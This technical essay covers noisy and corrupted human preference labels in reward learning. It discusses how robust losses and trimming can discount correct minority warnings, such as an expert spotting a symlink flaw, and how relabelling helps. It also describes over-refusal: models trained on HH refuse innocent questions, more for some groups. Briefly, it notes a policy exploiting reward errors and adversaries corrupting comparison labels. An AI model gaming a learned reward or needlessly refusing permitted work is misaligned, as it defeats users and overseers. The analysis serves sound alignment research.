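Heavy-tailed errors in the learned reward are different from the heavy-tailed rater errors discussed earlier. Using a t distribution for raters' mistakes protects the estimated weights, but the policy can exploit heavy-tailed errors in the reward. Both kinds of error can occur together. In a linear reward, the error on an output is the error in each weight times the corresponding feature, summed over features. If gross rating errors give length a small undeserved weight, and the reference policy's answer lengths are heavy-tailed, the reward error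 is heavy-tailed too, however small the weight. Limiting each label's influence on the weights therefore doesn't guarantee a safe policy. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward does prevent this failure, and Lee and colleagues bounded theirs by passing it through a function that levels off at both ends.

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, which mostly appeared to have light tails. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 units of divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The tests measured rewards rather than errors, and both models are small and old by current standards.

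### Pessimism over a confidence set

A pessimistic policy guards against a wrong reward by choosing the behaviour with the best worst-case result across all rewards that remain plausible. This result is usually measured against a reference policy. In that case, the system departs from the reference only when doing so is an improvement under every plausible reward.

The set of plausible rewards has to allow for bad labels. In the harm example with the ten-step reversal, an ordinary 95% interval for the penalty under the Bradley–Terry model runs from −0.87 to 0.38. Even the most cautious value, 0.38, is only about a sixth of the original 2.26.

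Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give a method with guarantees for this case. An adversary may alter up to a known fraction $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons, including the behaviours compared as well as the labels. In the version for incomplete data, the method has three steps:

1. Fit the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood, which ignores the fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels that the reward explains worst.
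2. Keep every reward that explains the whole dataset almost as well as this estimate, with extra slack that grows with $\varepsilon$.
3. Find the policy with the best worst-case advantage over the reference across all the rewards in this set.

In the first step, the trimming algorithm alternates between fitting the reward and dropping the least probable labels. In example B with a feature difference of 10, one round drops the odd label and restores the weight to 1.99. With a difference of 100, an algorithm that starts from zero would probably fit the odd label first and then discard a correct one. The version for well-covered data also screens out pairs with unusual features, which might catch this error.

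Trimming too many labels causes the same problem as assuming too many lapses. Dropping five of the 100 ordinary labels in example B removes five honest mistakes and raises the weight from 1.99 to 2.53.

The guarantees depend on how well the data cover the possible behaviours. If the comparisons vary in every direction of the features, the bound on lost performance is nearly proportional to the contaminated fraction $\varepsilon$. If they cover only what is needed to evaluate a good policy, the bound grows as $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, and a second algorithm improves this to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ under a further condition. Reducing contamination from 4% to 1% cuts the first bound to about a quarter of its value, the second to about 70%, and the third to half. If contamination stays fixed, more data doesn't bring any of these bounds to zero.

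Rare harms are a problem here too. The strongest guarantee requires the variation in every feature to be at least about five times the contamination rate, if the features are scaled to have length at most 1. At 1% contamination, a harm that is either present or absent would have to appear in exactly one of the two answers in at least 5% of the comparisons. If it does so in fewer than 1%, an adversary could reverse every relevant label, and no method could recover the penalty for the harm from the comparisons alone.

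The slack in the second step can also make the method too cautious to be useful. For single-step tasks, the slack includes a term of $6\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ per label, where $d$ is the number of features. With 1% contamination and 100 features, this term is 0.6. In example B, a reward of zero explains the ordinary labels only about 0.33 per label worse than the best weight does. With labels of similar quality, the set would therefore include the zero reward, and leaving the reference policy would not improve the worst case. Staying at the reference is safe when the reference is safe, but the system then learns nothing from the labels.

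*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several agents, each with its own reward. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. The bounds limit how much the agents could still gain from such changes. With full coverage, the bound is again nearly proportional to $\varepsilon$. If the data cover only an equilibrium and each agent's deviations from it, the bound grows like $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Both bounds grow in proportion to the number of agents.

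The algorithms for these two results would be too slow in practice. Nika and colleagues therefore give a faster one that keeps the $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ rate for a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate their choices.

Both papers assume that rewards are linear in known features. Mandal and colleagues report preliminary simulations in a large grid world and leave language models to future work. Extending the guarantees to neural reward models would require a provably robust method for fitting nonlinear rewards, and Nika and colleagues know of none.

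## When the outlying rating is the correct one

Robust methods identify a gross error only by how badly it fits the other labels, but a correct label can fit just as badly. If one rater notices a security flaw or a dangerous instruction that everyone else missed, the data look the same as if that rater had clicked the wrong button. The main objection to robust models is that the labels they discount most may include the ones a developer most needs.

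### Nine approvals and one objection

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a flaw that is easy to overlook. The task was to write a function that opens only files inside one safe folder. ChatGPT's solution checked whether the file's path started with the folder's name. An attacker could get around this check with a symbolic link, or with another folder whose name starts the same way.

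Suppose ten people score this function on a scale where 10 is excellent and harmful code can score below zero. Between them, nine give two 7s, five 8s and two 9s. The tenth, a security expert, gives a very low score. The table shows the estimated reward with a flat prior and a fixed spread of 1.

| Error model | Nine approvals only | Expert gives 0 | Expert gives −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 8.0 | 7.2 | −2.8 |
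| Student-t, five degrees of freedom | 8.0 | 7.9 | 8.0 |

As in example A, the t model almost ignores the most extreme score. If the expert gives 0, both models still rate the function highly, but the Gaussian model ranks it below an alternative that averages 7.5, while the t model ranks it above. The Gaussian model is safer here only by accident, because a 0 entered by mistake would have lowered its estimate just as much.

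The t model gives the expert's 0 a weight of 0.09 and every other score a weight of about 1, which singles out the objection. But this helps only if someone reads the lowest-weighted ratings before training continues.

Both models also treat the nine approvals as independent evidence that the function is sound, which is a mistake if the nine raters would have approved it even with a flaw. Suppose 1% of such functions have a serious flaw, an expert objects to 90% of the flawed ones, and any rater objects to 2% of the sound ones. After nine approvals and one expert objection, the chance of a flaw is about one in two billion if ordinary raters also object to 90% of the flawed functions, but 17% if they object to only 10%.

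Low detection rates are realistic for code. McAleese and colleagues had contractors review programs in which other contractors had planted subtle bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program, yet language models trained or prompted to criticize code caught substantially more of the bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the short reviews, and secondarily to gaps in specialist knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. Their critic model also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless".

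### What a single label can reveal

Luo and colleagues, who developed RW-DPO, prove a limit on how well any method can identify flipped labels. Suppose the true reward is known, a pair has a margin of $m$, and its only label is equally likely to be flipped or not. The best possible test then errs with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|m|}}.$$

The best test calls a label flipped whenever it contradicts the true reward. It fails exactly when the rater's original choice was wrong, so its error rate is the Bradley–Terry probability of an ordinary mistake. A single label is not enough to distinguish a wrong choice from a right one recorded backwards.

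Finding every flip in a dataset of $n$ comparisons is much harder. Luo and colleagues prove that it is possible, with a probability that approaches 1 as the dataset grows, if every margin is somewhat larger than $\ln n$. If every margin were exactly $\ln n$, the test would make about one mistake in the whole dataset. For the HH dataset, which has about 169,000 comparisons, $\ln n$ is about 12, while raters who are right 90% of the time correspond to a margin of only 2.2. If a fixed share of the margins stays below some constant as the dataset grows, the chance of finding every flip falls to zero.

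Flips are usually much rarer than one in two, which makes a contradicted label less suspicious. If 2% of labels are flipped, the probability that a contradicted label is a flip is

$$\frac{0.02\,e^{m}}{0.02\,e^{m} + 0.98}.$$

| Margin in the model | Error of the best test at even odds | Chance of a flip when 2% are flipped | Same, if the true margin is half as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 13% | 5% |
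| 5 | 0.7% | 75% | 20% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 98% | 53% |

A flip becomes the more likely explanation only at a margin of about 3.9. The last column shows the effect of overconfidence in the model. If the true margins were half as large as the model's estimates, a developer who discards labels with a calculated 75% probability of being flipped would be wrong four times in five.

Overconfidence can also reinforce itself. As Luo and colleagues point out, giving contradicted labels less weight makes the margins grow further. RW-DPO's rescaling compensates for this growth, but it can't correct a margin that has the wrong sign.

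A wrong sign matters most when the label is a true warning. The formula above assumes the model's ranking is correct, so it can explain a label that contradicts the model only as a flip or an ordinary mistake. Suppose instead that the model ranks one pair in a hundred backwards because it misses a flaw that raters can see. At a margin of 8, about 33% of the labels that contradict the model are then correct and 66% are flips. At a margin of 5, about 27% are correct and 55% are flips. The rest are ordinary mistakes in both cases. A larger margin makes an ordinary mistake less likely, but it isn't evidence against a true warning, because the margin comes from the same model that missed the flaw.

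The flags are much less reliable in practice than the formula suggests. In Luo and colleagues' language-model experiments, where 10% to 30% of labels were flipped, at most half of the labels that RW-DPO flagged were flips. If only 2% of labels were flipped, and RW-DPO caught the same share of flips and wrongly flagged the same share of correct labels, about one flag in 20 would be correct.

### Whose labels look like errors

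A robust method may also remove the judgements of people who simply see things differently. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters preferred opposite answers on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, excluding cases where all the preferences were slight. More than 75% of these disagreements involved matters such as length, style or an ambiguous prompt. Factual mistakes and other faults in the answers contributed to 14% of the disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other. In some of those cases, one rater had probably caught something the others missed.

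Reward models tend to hide these disagreements. One model, trained on aggregated scores from the HelpSteer2 dataset, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed, and still 1.34 points apart when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions. The original public version of HelpSteer2 also leaves out pairs with high disagreement.

Robust losses can reduce a minority's influence further. Suppose 15% of raters sincerely prefer the shorter of two answers, and the starting model gives each answer half the time. The table shows how often a fully trained model would give the shorter answer with $\beta = 1$.

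| Training loss | Share of shorter answers |
|---|---|
| DPO | 15% |
| DPO with a lapse rate of 10% | 11% |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 2$ | 3% |
| Hölder-DPO, default setting | approaches 0% |

As in example B, the last three losses treat some of the less common labels as errors and so exaggerate the majority's preference.

Some methods deliberately suppress unusual tastes along with mistakes. In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train image generators and try to suppress "minority samples", a term they use for both. For one pair of pictures, 18 of the 25 people they asked preferred the picture that the dataset's label had rejected. Their method gives less weight to a label if the model's predictions for that pair contradict it or fluctuate during training. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered one quality score from 0.16 to zero, which is a reason to want such a method.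 But those flips were random, so the result is weak evidence about whether unusual tastes do similar harm.

Removing raters entirely carries the same risk. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common ways of identifying spammers from their labels. They used a safety dataset in which earlier checks had classed 19 of 123 raters as spammers, and a survey in which 40 of 207 respondents were spammers. The filters often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers. When the filters removed more than about 5% of raters, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine raters. In the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than treating everyone as genuine.

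The filters failed partly because they relied on spammers answering at random. Most spammers were indistinguishable from other raters, and the recognizable ones gave nearly the same answer every time. Someone who always answers "safe" will agree with the majority on most items, while a careful rater who objects now and then may look less reliable. This matters less for comparisons, because if the two answers appear in random order, always choosing the one on the left is equivalent to choosing at random.

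Evidence about particular groups is less direct. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied the same safety dataset, in which every rater judged the same 350 conversations. They fitted simple rules to each demographic group's labels. For most groups, these rules picked out some conversations that the group considered unsafe and the overall majority considered safe. In one such conversation, a chatbot responded to a claim that the Earth is flat by kindly changing the subject. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues don't claim that demographic identity causes such differences.

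In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when training discards disagreement among raters. They collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and used five ways of handling disagreement to train models to be less toxic.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
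|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.242 |
| Average for each item | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater's score for each item | 0.146 |
| Only items with full agreement | 0.039 |

The last result may be due to a lack of data, because raters disagreed on about 85% of the items. But averaging also leaves one score per item, and it did much better than a majority vote. One rater's strong objection shifts an average but usually doesn't change a majority vote. The choice of raters mattered less. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's.

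These experiments show that the risk is real, but not how large it is for heavy-tailed or lapse models, because none of them measured whose labels such models discount.

### Why keeping every label can harm minorities too

Unfiltered errors don't affect all groups equally. A harm to a small group may appear in only a few comparisons, like the rare harm in the earlier example. There, one reversed label removed the penalty under the Bradley–Terry model but not under the lapse model.

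Chehbouni and colleagues found that training on HH can make a model refuse innocent questions, more often for some demographic groups than for others. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part of the dataset. This is evidence that poor data can harm minorities, but it concerns unbalanced topics and vague instructions at least as much as gross errors.

Whether a robust model helps a minority depends on who labels the relevant pairs. If most raters recognize the harm, the model limits the effect of an occasional mistaken label, but if most miss it, the model discounts the correct labels from the few who recognize it as careless errors.

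### Relabelling and other remedies

The usual remedy is to collect a second label on each pair where the model's prediction contradicts the first. How much this helps depends on whether the second reviewer would notice the flaw. The table again assumes that 1% of answers are flawed and that any reviewer objects to 2% of sound answers. Every reviewer has a 90% chance of objecting to an obvious flaw. An expert has the same chance of objecting to a subtle flaw, but an ordinary rater has only a 10% chance. An ordinary rater raises the first objection in each case.

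| Flaw and second reviewer | Chance of a flaw after the first objection | If the second reviewer approves | If the second reviewer objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious flaw, ordinary rater | 31% | 4% | 95% |
| Subtle flaw, ordinary rater | 5% | 4% | 20% |
| Subtle flaw, expert | 5% | 0.5% | 69% |

A second label from an ordinary rater works well for obvious flaws and costs little. For subtle flaws, another ordinary rater's approval is almost worthless, and a developer who treats it as decisive will dismiss most of the correct warnings.

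The choice of pairs to recheck also matters. *RLTHF* starts with labels from a language model and sends only the doubtful ones to people. It reports accuracy comparable to full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human effort. However, a reward model supplied the ground-truth labels for HH, so the test could not count warnings that the reward model had missed.

*Preference VLM* (2025), which trains agents on labels from a vision-language model, treats the most strongly contradicted labels as noise and sends people a sample of the uncertain ones. This may be sensible for machine-made labels, but with human safety labels it would skip the group most likely to contain a true warning.

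Using a language model as the second reviewer is cheaper, but it can miss the same subtle harms. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared an automated safety judge with two human experts on 270 responses. The judge missed 26 harmful ones, which the paper reports as 9.6%, a share of all the responses, but its other figures imply that the judge missed about 13% of the harmful ones. McAleese and colleagues also found that their critic models sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic invented fewer bugs than the critic alone and caught a similar number of real ones.

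Expert review is more valuable because experts can be both more perceptive and more consistent. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that in 48% of conversations where experts judged a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding, while no two experts disagreed in this way.

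The main drawback is the time that review takes. When flaws are subtle, 10,000 answers would draw about 208 objections, only 10 of them to flawed answers. McAleese and colleagues' contractors needed 50 minutes per answer. At that rate, reviewing the 208 answers would take about 170 hours, compared with more than 8,000 hours for all 10,000.

Rater identities are easy to record, but estimating reliability also requires several people to label the same items. Knowing who objected can show whether the objection came from a security expert or from someone who objects to everything, but not whether a group of dissenters is right. The method that Chhan and colleagues use to find minority views grew out of work on detecting cartels, groups that try to manipulate a vote. Cartels and groups with a minority view produce the same pattern of labels. Fleisig and colleagues recommend also using evidence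 such as the time spent on each task and test questions with known answers.

Written reasons can make an objection checkable. Yeh and colleagues collected explanations with 480 labels, which helped them separate plain mistakes from differences in taste. Oesterling and colleagues object that giving reasons adds a lot of work and that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. The second problem matters less for a factual warning. If a rater writes that a symbolic link gets around the folder check, a programmer can test the claim regardless of how the rater reached it. Asking for a reason only when someone objects would limit the extra writing to about 2% of the answers in this example.

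Safety labels also justify a lower threshold for acting on an objection. If approving a flawed answer does 100 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, a developer should act on any objection with more than about a 1% chance of being right. In the table, the chance that an objection about a subtle flaw is right stays above that threshold after an ordinary rater approves the answer, and falls below it only after an expert does. For style, where both mistakes are about equally bad, the threshold would be 50%.

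Oesterling and colleagues suggest a similar one-sided approach, in which the rules learned from underrepresented groups can only add to what counts as unsafe. The drawback is overcaution. Without expert review, acting on all 208 objections would reject 198 sound answers to catch 10 flawed ones. If the false objections concentrate on questions about particular groups, those groups will get more needless refusals. Setting a different threshold also requires knowing how serious each potential harm is, and Chehbouni and colleagues point out that HH doesn't record this.

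Even perfect review of every objection would miss most of the subtle flaws. In the example, the first rater raises no objection to 90 of the 100 flawed answers, so nothing marks them for a second look. To find the missed flaws, experts would have to review a random sample of the answers that everyone approved.
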